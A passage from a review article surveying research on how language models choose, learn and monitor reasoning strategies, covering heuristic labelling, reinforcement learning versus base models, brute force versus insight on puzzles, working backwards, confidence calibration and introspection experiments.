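A program divides a trace into units that each carry out one intention, and a language model gives each unit one or more labels. Routine calculation, which uses no heuristic, has its own label. In the paper's example, a solver must find how many chickens and how many rabbits make up a group of 120 animals with 328 legs. Writing c + r = 120 and 2c + 4r = 328 counts as introducing notation. The solver then starts trying 0, 1 and 2 rabbits, which counts as exploring particular cases, and says this will take too long, which counts as reflection on the method.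 Eliminating c to get 2r = 88 counts as using a known tool.

To check the labels, four of the researchers agreed on labels for 48 traces with 1,598 units. The best labelling model, Grok-4.1-Fast, reached an F1 score of 77%, and the open model they used by default, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 70%. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that it finds.) A second measure, which corrects for chance agreement, was much higher, at 0.91 and 0.89, but it also counts agreement that a heuristic is absent, and most heuristics are absent from most units.

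These scores are good enough to compare large groups of traces, but not to trust a single label. They also average over all eleven families, so they don't show how well the models recognise a rare one. Song and colleagues don't report what share of the labels went to working backwards, so SHAPE doesn't yet settle how often reasoning models work backwards.

### When a small change calls for a new approach

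A model that has only memorised solution methods should apply the old method to a problem that looks familiar but needs a new one. Song and colleagues tested this with MATH-Perturb, a set of difficult competition problems that each come as an original, a simple variant and a hard variant. Both variants change the wording only slightly, but the original method still works on the simple variant and fails on the hard one.

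They represented each trace as eleven shares, one for each family, and compared the shares using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no family in common. For Qwen3-8B, the average divergence was 0.043 between the original and the simple variant and 0.066 between the original and the hard one. Accuracy was 96% on the originals, 94% on the simple variants and 84% on the hard ones. The other five models were also less accurate on the hard variants, and their heuristics changed more.

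If there were only two heuristics, a divergence of 0.043 would mean that the share of one rose from 30% to 54%, and a divergence of 0.066 would mean that it rose from 30% to about 60%. The mix of heuristics therefore varies a lot even when the method can stay the same, and only modestly more when a new method is needed.

The extra change was already present in the first five units of the traces, where Qwen3-8B had a divergence of 0.190 on the hard variants and 0.160 on the simple ones. So the models began the hard variants somewhat differently, which suggests that the change doesn't come only from a model checking more when it is in trouble. This early difference is evidence against the idea that the models fail by blindly repeating the old approach, though Song and colleagues accept that this may still happen in particular cases. It is only weak evidence of good control, because a different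 mix of heuristics can be just as unsuitable as the old one.

### How far trained models resemble their base models

Song and colleagues used the same eleven shares to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Each successful solution becomes a point, and solutions with similar shares are close together. Around each of the base model's solutions they drew a neighbourhood just large enough to reach its third-nearest other solution from the base model. They then calculated two numbers:

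- **Density** is the average number of these neighbourhoods that contain a solution from the trained model, divided by three. A solution that falls inside six neighbourhoods scores 2.
- **Coverage** is the share of the neighbourhoods that contain at least one solution from the trained model.

For four pairs of base and trained models, density was between 1.22 and 1.53, and coverage was 71%, 87%, 89% and 95%. For two pairs of unrelated base models, density was below 0.6 and coverage below 45%. Trained models still use mixes of heuristics that their own base models use.

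It is less clear whether the trained models use a narrower range of heuristics. If a trained model were identical to its base model and produced the same number of solutions, a neighbourhood would contain none of the trained model's solutions only if the three solutions nearest its centre all came from the base model. The probability of that is 1/8, so coverage would be about 87.5%. Three of the four pairs are at or above roughly that level, and only Olmo-3-7B, at 71%, shows a clear loss of range. Density would be about 1 for identical models, so the higher densities observed suggest that trained models use the already common mixes of heuristics more often.

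The shares don't measure the order of the steps or how they fit together. A trained model could combine familiar heuristics into a plan that its base model never produces, and its solutions would still fall inside the old neighbourhoods.

### Making a model name its heuristic

The same list can be used in training. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the plan-only version, the model was prompted to state its goal and subgoals before solving the problem. In the heuristic version, the prompt also listed the eleven families, and the model had to choose one before each major step and explain why it applied. Both versions used the same data, reward and length of training. In the final tests, all models got an ordinary prompt without the list.

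| Model | Accuracy before training | After plan-only training | After heuristic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.9% | 42.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.0% | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

These are averages over five sets of problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The DeepSeek model's gain of 7.0 points is relative to plan-only training, which had made that model worse. Its gain over the untrained model is 2.9 points. The other two gains over plan-only training, 1.1 and 1.4 points, are hard to distinguish from chance, since repeated runs of the same training sometimes differed by much more. There was also no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning without a planning prompt, so it is unclear whether naming heuristics works better than that.

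One pair of answers illustrates what the training might change. The problem is to find the probability that three different whole numbers from 1 to 6 can be the sides of a triangle. The plan-only model went through all 20 triples, wrongly accepted 2, 3 and 5, and answered 8/20. The heuristic-trained model counted the triples that fail, grouped by their longest side. There are 1, 2, 4 and 6 failing triples for longest sides of 3, 4, 5 and 6, which leaves 7 of the 20 that can form a triangle. Both models enumerated, but the second organised the work so that it had less to check. Song and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration and don't report how often the trained models' answers differed in this way.

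### Whether training creates strategies or selects them

Gandhi and colleagues found that a base model needs some useful habits before reinforcement learning can improve it much. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the training teaches no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

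Their main evidence comes from pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, their base models caught up and then overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

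This can happen with just two problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

A model can guess a right answer with bad reasoning, and is more likely to do so over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

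They also measured how predictable a trained model's solutions are to its base model, and found that these resemble the solutions the base model is most likely to write. This part of the evidence is thin because it rests on 16 responses from each model to two competition problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on the traces of a stronger one, raised the small model's results at every value of k. A model can evidently learn new ways of reasoning, but in these experiments it learned them from another model's text.

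The training algorithm gives a reason to expect this result. If all of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. Even so, pass@k can't show that a strategy was present in any useful sense. With enough attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers therefore have to decide how many attempts should count, and a model that produces a method once in a thousand attempts can't be said to use it.

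### Building procedures out of small steps

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would lead to different results. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point to ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Such results are hard to interpret because nobody knows everything that was in a large model's pretraining text, so a strategy that looks new may have been in there.

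Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw only chains of these single steps and their reverses. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution written in single steps was too long to fit.

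The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a solution with invalid steps could also have earned it. But the model increasingly learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

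Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because a successful attempt can contain invalid steps, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy those too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so a step that is more common in failures than in successes becomes less likely, even if it sometimes appears in a success.

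Even with reinforcement learning, the shortcuts hardly appeared unless pretraining had included sustained runs of reducing steps. Isolated reducing steps were not enough, even when there were as many of them overall. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning combines components that the base model has already learned, which fits what happened to Llama in Countdown.

They found much the same in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of the test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, with 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing difficulty. It also used a shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required. The expression "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" reduces to X because the part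 in brackets is always false. The model applied this shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 test circuits.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce methods that are new in practice, at least when the answer has to be short. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens for most of their tests, which puts far less pressure on a model to find shortcuts. The shortcuts are also more like an expert recognising a familiar pattern than a decision to work backwards.

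Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes the model's final output probabilities but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The two findings are compatible because representing errors is only a small part of reasoning.

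### A learned strategy that gives way to guessing

Even a strategy that training has clearly strengthened may not last when problems get harder. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run functions in reverse. Given a function's code and an output, the model has to find two inputs that produce that output. It can work backwards, undoing the function step by step to derive the inputs, or it can guess whole inputs and test them.

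On unseen functions similar to those in training, the trained model was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its traces. Pang and Wang then tested it on three harder sets: one with longer outputs, one that asked for more solutions, and one with functions that change the length of the string. On these sets, derivation fell below 50%, and the model mostly failed by listing guesses until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. The derivation figures are generous, since any trace that wasn't pure guessing counted as derivation.

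So this model had the strategy but stopped using it on the problems where guessing was least likely to work, as the control version of the sceptical claim predicts. Mixing in functions with exactly one correct input for each output, where derivation leads to a definite answer, nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder sets, and accuracy rose considerably with it. This happened even though the added problems were not clearly harder than the others and were less like the final test, which asked for several solutions.

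## Whether models pick a better strategy when one is available

The model that Pang and Wang trained could derive a function's inputs from its output, but it went back to guessing on harder problems. A model can therefore have a strategy and fail to choose it. To test for this, researchers need problems with at least two possible approaches, one much better than the other, and a way to tell which one the model used.

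### Puzzles with a short solution and a long one

In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) used puzzles from Braingle, a website where people post them. They took the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users rated hardest. Students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, which left 242 in mathematics and 236 in logic. The puzzles require little specialist knowledge, and many can be solved either by an insight that shortens the work or by checking possibilities one at a time.

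The researchers gave the puzzles to seven models: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ordinary language model DeepSeek-V3, and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They had o3 judge whether each solution used brute force, which they defined as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities. Typical signs were guessing and checking, running code, or doing more computation than a person could manage. The researchers also classified the website's human solutions to identify the puzzles on which only the model used brute force. The table gives these as a percentage of all puzzles.

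| Model | Mathematics, plain prompt | Mathematics, hint and ban on brute force | Logic, plain prompt | Logic, hint and ban on brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.5% | 3.7% | 15.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.2% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 30.8% | 32.0% |

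Han and colleagues' conclusion that language models "frequently default to exhaustive search" describes the weaker models better than o3. On the math puzzles, o3 used brute force 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the human solutions. The gap was wider on the logic puzzles, at 17.9% for o3 and 8.5% for the human solutions. On 7.5% of the math puzzles, the human solution used brute force and o3 did not.

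These figures describe how models and people present their solutions, which may differ from how they found them. People who post a solution usually leave out their failed attempts. OpenAI hides o3's raw trace, so readers can't check whether the model searched at length before writing up a neat argument. Both models and people may use more trial and error than the figures show.

### One puzzle solved both ways

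Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. How much does each have?

Let S be Sandy's amount, U be Sue's, and x be the sum that changes hands. Then U − S = 2x and 2S − U = 3x, so S = 5x and U = 7x. Because Sue has at most a million, x is at most 142,857. A solver could check each of these values to see whether moving the first digit of 7x to the end gives 5x.

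A much shorter method is to write the digit's move as an equation. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, the first digit is d, and the other digits form the number R. Then U = d × 10^(n−1) + R and S = 10R + d. Since 7S = 5U, 65R = d × (5 × 10^(n−1) − 7). The left side is divisible by 5 but the expression in brackets isn't, so d must be 5. This leaves 13R = 5 × 10^(n−1) − 7. Of the possible lengths, only n = 6 makes R a whole number, 38,461. Sue therefore has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

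Without special instructions, o3 worked out the ratio of 5 to 7 and gave the right amounts, but its only justification was that a direct check confirmed them. When prompted to avoid brute force, it wrote out the argument about digits. Han and colleagues take this to mean that o3 first tried all the values and found the insight only when prompted. But o3's first answer shows no trials. The model might instead have recognised the digits, which are the repeating decimals of 5/13 and 7/13.

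### What the ban and the hints changed

When o3 was told that brute force would earn no credit, the share of mathematics puzzles on which only o3 used brute force fell from 9.5% to 4.2%. Its accuracy was 79.6% both with and without this instruction. This suggests that o3 often used brute force when it didn't need to, and that doing so didn't improve its accuracy. But the same prompt also encouraged o3 to leave trial and error out of its written solution, so the real change in method may be smaller.

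Hints had a larger effect on o3 in logic. With a hint specific to each puzzle, the share fell from 15.9% to 6.9%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.4% to 70.0%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hardly changed its approach with any prompt. A prompt can bring out an insight only if the model can find or use it.

Han and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models to summarise the human solutions. Models used brute force more often on puzzles whose solutions they couldn't summarise accurately. Some apparently poor choices therefore probably happen because the model doesn't understand the better method.

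In one puzzle, o3 missed a better strategy for finding a six-digit number from several clues. The longest clue involved adding the number to its five rotations (for 167234, these include 416723 and 341672). Across these six numbers, each digit appears once in every position, so the total is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The published solution starts with this clue because it quickly rules out most numbers. But o3 left it until last, after building a much longer list of candidates, and then added up the rotations directly. Han and colleagues suggest that the model saves the longest clues for last, which is often sensible but was a mistake here.

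### Planning from the goal end

"Insight" covers many strategies. Working backwards is easier to isolate because researchers can choose problems that are easier to solve starting from the goal, as Ren, Ichter and Majumdar did in *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024).

For example, a town of one-way streets might have three roads leaving every junction near the start, but only one road into the goal and only one into the junction before it. Tracing the route back from the goal then involves few or no choices. The language models still planned worse when they had to write the plan backwards.

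Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, attribute better results on graph planning and similar tasks to flipping the problem. In the example, this means reversing every street and swapping the start and the goal. The model then plans forwards through the flipped town, and reversing its route solves the original problem.

The flipped problem contains the same streets and routes as the original. The models could evidently use the easier end of the problem, but they were bad at writing a plan from its last step to its first. For such a model, working forwards may be the right choice even on a problem that a person would solve backwards, and an instruction to work backwards could make its results worse. The experiment used models from 2024, so current reasoning models may not share this weakness.

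### Training models to reason in reverse

Liu and colleagues searched three standard collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, and picked 171 that they judged quicker to solve backwards. Small open models did badly on these and often reached their length limit. GPT-5 did better but still failed on some. If models are bad at working backwards, training might help.

The researchers found five kinds of error: missing some possible cases, miscalculating, assuming something without checking it, ignoring a condition in the question, and reaching the length limit. Large commercial models made no obvious miscalculations and stayed within the limit, but they made the other three kinds of error.

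Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of guiding a forward search. They expect working backwards to help because the goal then limits each step. But a solver can overlook a case or ignore a condition in either direction, so the errors alone don't establish that direction was the cause. Showing that would require comparing them with the errors on problems that are easier to solve forwards.

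To create training data, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn existing problems into reverse questions and solve them by reasoning backward from the goal. They then fine-tuned four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of forward and backward solutions. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a model had to begin each answer with a marker for forward or backward reasoning, and a separate classifier rewarded it for picking the direction that suited the problem.

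The model also earned a reward of cos(πL/2M) for a correct answer, where L is the answer's length and M is the maximum length. A correct answer earns 0.92 if it uses a quarter of the allowed length and 0.38 if it uses three quarters. The training therefore favoured short correct answers as well as a suitable direction.

On the 171 problems, the largest model's average score rose from 80.7% to 85.1%, and its answers became 29% shorter. The average weights the three collections equally, although judging by the scores, they appear to have contributed 79, 80 and 12 problems. By that count, the trained model solved 158 of the 171 problems, five more than before. The smallest model improved more, from 54.7% to 65.2%.

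It is unclear how much of this came from working backwards, because the study didn't include a model with the same training on forward solutions only. The reward for short answers would shorten solutions whether the model worked forwards or backwards. Fine-tuning on the mixed solutions lowered the largest model's average on the four full test sets from 87.4% to 86.0%, and the average rose to 87.9% only after reinforcement learning.

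The training made the model vary its direction of reasoning with the problem. It reasoned backwards on 12% of GSM8K problems, 22% of AIME problems and 30% of MATH-500 problems, but on 79% of a set of 300 reverse questions. The reverse questions were of the same three types as the training questions, so the model may simply have recognised their form. One type involves finding the error in a given solution, which hardly counts as working backwards. On MATH-500, the model also reasoned backwards about twice as often as the researchers' own sorting of the problems would suggest.

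### Strategies a model has but seldom uses

Liu and colleagues taught their models strategies by example. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, instead looked for strategies that a model already uses. They studied three Qwen2.5-Instruct models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are ordinary language models and write much shorter solutions than reasoning models. Their procedure has four steps:

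1. Sample many solutions from the model and record its internal activations in the early and middle parts of each.
2. Group solutions with similar activations, letting the algorithm decide how many groups there are.
3. Read correct solutions from each group and merge the groups that follow the same general procedure. This produced seven candidate strategies.
4. Write a short instruction for each candidate and check, on new problems, that it moves the model's solutions towards the matching groups.

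For comparison, the researchers also tried worked examples of each strategy and placebo instructions of the same length that named no procedure. Five strategies passed: breaking the problem into steps, setting up equations, applying a formula, working backwards, and asking how the solution would change if a condition were different. The instructions moved the solutions 88% as far as the worked examples did, and the placebos had almost no effect. The models therefore respond consistently to "work backwards", although this doesn't show that they do it well.

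Without instructions, a model mostly used a single strategy on each problem. Cui and colleagues gave the model more attempts at problems where all its first attempts had failed. It solved substantially more of them by switching to the best alternative strategy than by continuing with its usual strategy or sampling without instructions.

However, they chose the best alternative for each problem after seeing the results, which gives switching an unfair advantage. Suppose the usual strategy and four alternatives each have a 10% chance of solving a problem with the extra attempts. If the chances are independent, at least one of the four alternatives will succeed 34% of the time. Picking that one afterwards would make switching look more than three times as good as keeping the usual strategy, even though all five strategies are equally good.

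Two examples in the paper also suggest that some failures did not come from the choice of strategy. In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the model has to find the probability that the sum is even. The model wrote that the numbers must be both even or both odd, but then counted only the case in which both people pick 2, and answered 1/36. When instructed to break the problem into steps, it also counted the 25 pairs of odd primes and got 26/36, or 13/18.

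In the other example, the model used coordinates to find the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners. It wrote the slope of one side as −4/3 instead of 4/3, so it got the wrong area. A different method based on a formula for the circle's radius gave the right answer. But coordinates would also have worked with the correct sign, so another attempt with the same strategy might have been enough.

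### Using the alternatives in training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, but it can learn if another strategy produces even one right answer. Cui and colleagues based their training method on this. The model first attempts each problem twice without a strategy instruction and twice with each of the five instructions. The method then allocates an average of ten more attempts per problem, wherever they are most likely to produce a mix of right and wrong answers.

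For example, suppose the method's initial estimate is that an instruction will work in 30% of attempts, but the first two attempts fail. The method then estimates a 44% chance that at least one of three more attempts will give a right answer. If the initial estimate had been 10%, that chance would be 16%, and the method would be more likely to use the attempts elsewhere.

When an instruction leads to a right answer, the training update makes that solution more likely without the instruction. The trained model is therefore tested without instructions. It solved 26% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, while a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the same number of training attempts solved 17%. A version that used five generic instructions, such as making a plan or looking for an analogy, solved 19%.

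Cui and colleagues' trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed. It first solved 73% of these with a strategy other than the original model's usual one. That 73% makes up about 19% of all the problems the original model had failed. Some of them might still have been solvable with the usual strategy and more attempts, and Cui and colleagues don't report how many problems can be solved only with an unusual strategy.

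Overall accuracy improved modestly. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9% on mathematics tests, compared with 34.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 33.9% before any reinforcement learning. All these figures cover the five strategies together, so they don't show how much working backwards contributed.

During ordinary training, some instructions to use a strategy stopped having much effect before the model had begun to use that strategy by itself. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar in Countdown, where training weakened backward chaining. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues also train the model to keep following the instructions. Without this extra training, more groups of attempts all failed or all succeeded, and the final model was worse.

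### Learning which strategy is worth using

One right or wrong answer gives little information about the strategy behind it, because a good strategy can fail through a slip in the algebra, as the triangle shows, and a bad one can succeed by luck. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, therefore have the model carry out each strategy many times. They define a strategy's utility as the probability that a given model, with given settings, reaches a correct solution when it follows that strategy, so the utility can differ between models.

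A model wrote eight strategies for each of 32,000 problems and carried out each one 24 times. One strategy counted as better than another only if the results made this at least 90% likely. For example, 18 successes against 12 gives a probability of about 96%, so that pair was kept, while 15 against 12 gives about 80%, so that pair was dropped.

After this filter, 53,464 pairs remained. Eight strategies make 28 pairs per problem, or 896,000 in all, so only about 6% of the possible pairs showed a clear difference. Smaller differences would be hard to detect with 24 runs each, and every strategy gives much the same result on very easy or very hard problems.

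Zhang and colleagues had a larger model check these comparisons further, then used them to train a scoring model that is given only the problem and the proposed strategy. They also trained it on pairs of good and bad strategies that the larger model had written. They then used the scores as an extra reward in reinforcement learning, but only when the final answer was correct. Compared with the same training without the scores, average accuracy rose by 1.9, 2.6 and 2.9 points for three models.

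In a separate test, a trained model wrote 20 strategies for each of 600 problems and carried out each strategy once. A scoring model rated the strategies. The highest-scoring fifth led to correct answers 80.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the lowest-scoring fifth. The scoring model can therefore identify better strategies to some extent, but choosing well among the trained model's own strategies raised accuracy by less than four percentage points. A more accurate scoring model might find a larger gap.

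Teaching the models to write a strategy before the details made a bigger difference for two of the three. Before any reinforcement learning, it raised their averages by 4.5 and 5.2 points over similar training without a separate strategy, while the third gained only 0.2 points. For these models, having an explicit plan seems to matter more than which plan they choose. Song and colleagues likewise found mostly small gains when models had to name a heuristic in addition to planning.

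### What an improvement under instruction proves

When a model does better after an instruction, it may already have had the ability but chosen a poor strategy, or the instruction may have supplied part of the method. Which explanation is more likely depends on how much of the method the instruction contains. In the puzzle of getting from 1 to 100, an instruction that spells out when to halve and when to subtract contains the whole method, so success shows only that the model can follow it. If "work backwards from 100" is enough, the model has worked out the rest by itself, although the instruction still supplied the choice of which end to start from.

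Banning brute force is a small hint, because it implies that a better method exists. But it reveals much less than a hint about a particular puzzle, so o3's steady accuracy under the ban is the clearest sign in these studies that the model had an ability it didn't always use. The effect is limited to about one in twenty of the mathematics puzzles, and it may partly reflect a change in how o3 wrote up its solutions.

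In the strategy-switching experiment, the instructions were general, but the researchers chose the best one for each problem in hindsight. The results after training are better evidence because the model had to choose without help. They support the idea that small language models often fail on problems they could solve with a different strategy, and that training can improve their choice of strategy. This fits the control version of the sceptical claim.

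Poor choice is harder to separate from poor skill when the strategy is working backwards. The 2024 planning experiments suggest that models were worse at working backwards than forwards, in which case avoiding it was reasonable. Liu and colleagues trained the skill and the choice of when to use it together, so their gains could come from either, or from the reward for short answers. Researchers could separate choice from skill by first making each model solve the same problems in both directions and measuring its accuracy in each. A model chooses badly only if it keeps working forwards on problems that it solves more reliably backwards.

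## Whether models can monitor and steer their own reasoning

If a model could tell that working forwards wasn't making progress, it could switch to working backwards without anyone first measuring its accuracy in both directions. It would need monitoring to notice the problem and control to make the switch. Researchers have mostly studied monitoring through a model's confidence in its finished answer, because they can check that confidence against whether the answer is right.

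### How to score confidence

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two qualities of confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. It has high sensitivity, also called discrimination, if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

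Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence. The second gives its seven right answers 90% and its three wrong ones 80%. The first is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second is too confident overall, but its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The first model's error is zero. The second has a gap of 10 points on seven answers and 80 points on three, so its error is 31 points. A common measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores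 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 1.

Discrimination matters more for deciding when to try again. The second model would catch all its mistakes if it redid every answer with confidence below 85%, while the first cannot tell which answers to redo.

Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an early ordinary language model, had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was overconfident. They also report that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. The model therefore contains some information about likely mistakes that it doesn't express in its text.

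These probabilities are less useful for reasoning models. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its trace has usually already reached that answer, so the probability is close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found this in Gemini models with their thinking mode switched on. Ackerman notes that a model may still have had a useful signal before it settled on an answer.

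### Games that reward knowing one's limits

A model can express doubt without monitoring anything, because its training text is full of people expressing doubt about hard questions. Ackerman avoided this problem by adapting a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. It gains by giving the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself, and Ackerman tested the model beforehand to identify these. He used difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, both in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

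A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard for anyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured how strongly a model's decision to answer still correlated with whether it had been right in the earlier test.

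Many models showed a significant effect, but the highest correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. At that correlation, a model that gets half the questions right and chooses to answer half of them would answer 65% of the questions it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong. Newer models tended to do better, but few showed the effect on all four sets.

A model can score badly on this measure because its signal is poor or because it uses the signal badly. Ackerman therefore also correlated the decision to answer with the model's uncertainty in the earlier test, as shown by the probabilities it gave to the options. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so some models make moderate use of the uncertainty they have.

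Models also use misleading cues to decide when to pass. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models usually passed on too few questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

Another possible explanation is that "pass" becomes the most likely output when no single answer is very likely, without the model assessing its confidence. Ackerman tested a version in which the model only chose whether to answer or pass, without giving an answer, and found that models could still succeed.

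His second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the earlier test, told that its answer was wrong, and asked for a different one, but it isn't shown its earlier answer. In a neutral version, it is told that the earlier answer was lost and asked to choose again. If a model changes its answer 20% of the time in the neutral version and 60% when told it was wrong, it has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, or half the possible improvement. The best models also achieved about half.

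The models might have changed their answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making their choices noisier. Ackerman tested for each of these strategies, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of the strategies could explain. Even so, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure the first time. If they were anticipating their earlier answers as a person might, the answers they had been sure of should have been the easiest to avoid.

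Both games are good evidence that models have some information about their own knowledge and can act on it. But they test whether a model can judge a question or predict an answer, and neither requires it to judge whether a half-finished solution is worth continuing.

### Noticing a planted concept

Anthropic's introspection experiments test more directly whether a model has access to its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) changed Claude models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

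At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting concepts also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

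The ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might inject a thought, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the monitoring that reasoning needs. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. This suggests that Claude checks its output partly against an earlier internal state, and a reasoning model might catch mistakes the same way.

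It is less clear that the models recognise an injection as an internal event. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of the prompt, and may be detecting only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report that large open models often detect an injection but can't identify the concept, and make wrong guesses such as "apple". But *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text the same and still finds internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection. The models' reports therefore depend on the internal change, even if the models can't say much about it.

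A model may also fail to report a state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes adding a "pain" state to a model. The state changed what the model did, and researchers could still detect it in the activations where the model formed its answer. The model reported the state hardly more often than in matched control trials, but after training it could name the state without error.

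Noticing a planted concept is a different task from noticing that a solution has stalled, because every step of a hopeless approach may be normal. A reasoning model with weak introspection could still monitor its written reasoning well by rereading its trace. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, since the information passes through written text, but it could be just as useful for solving a problem.

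### What a model can report and what it reasons with

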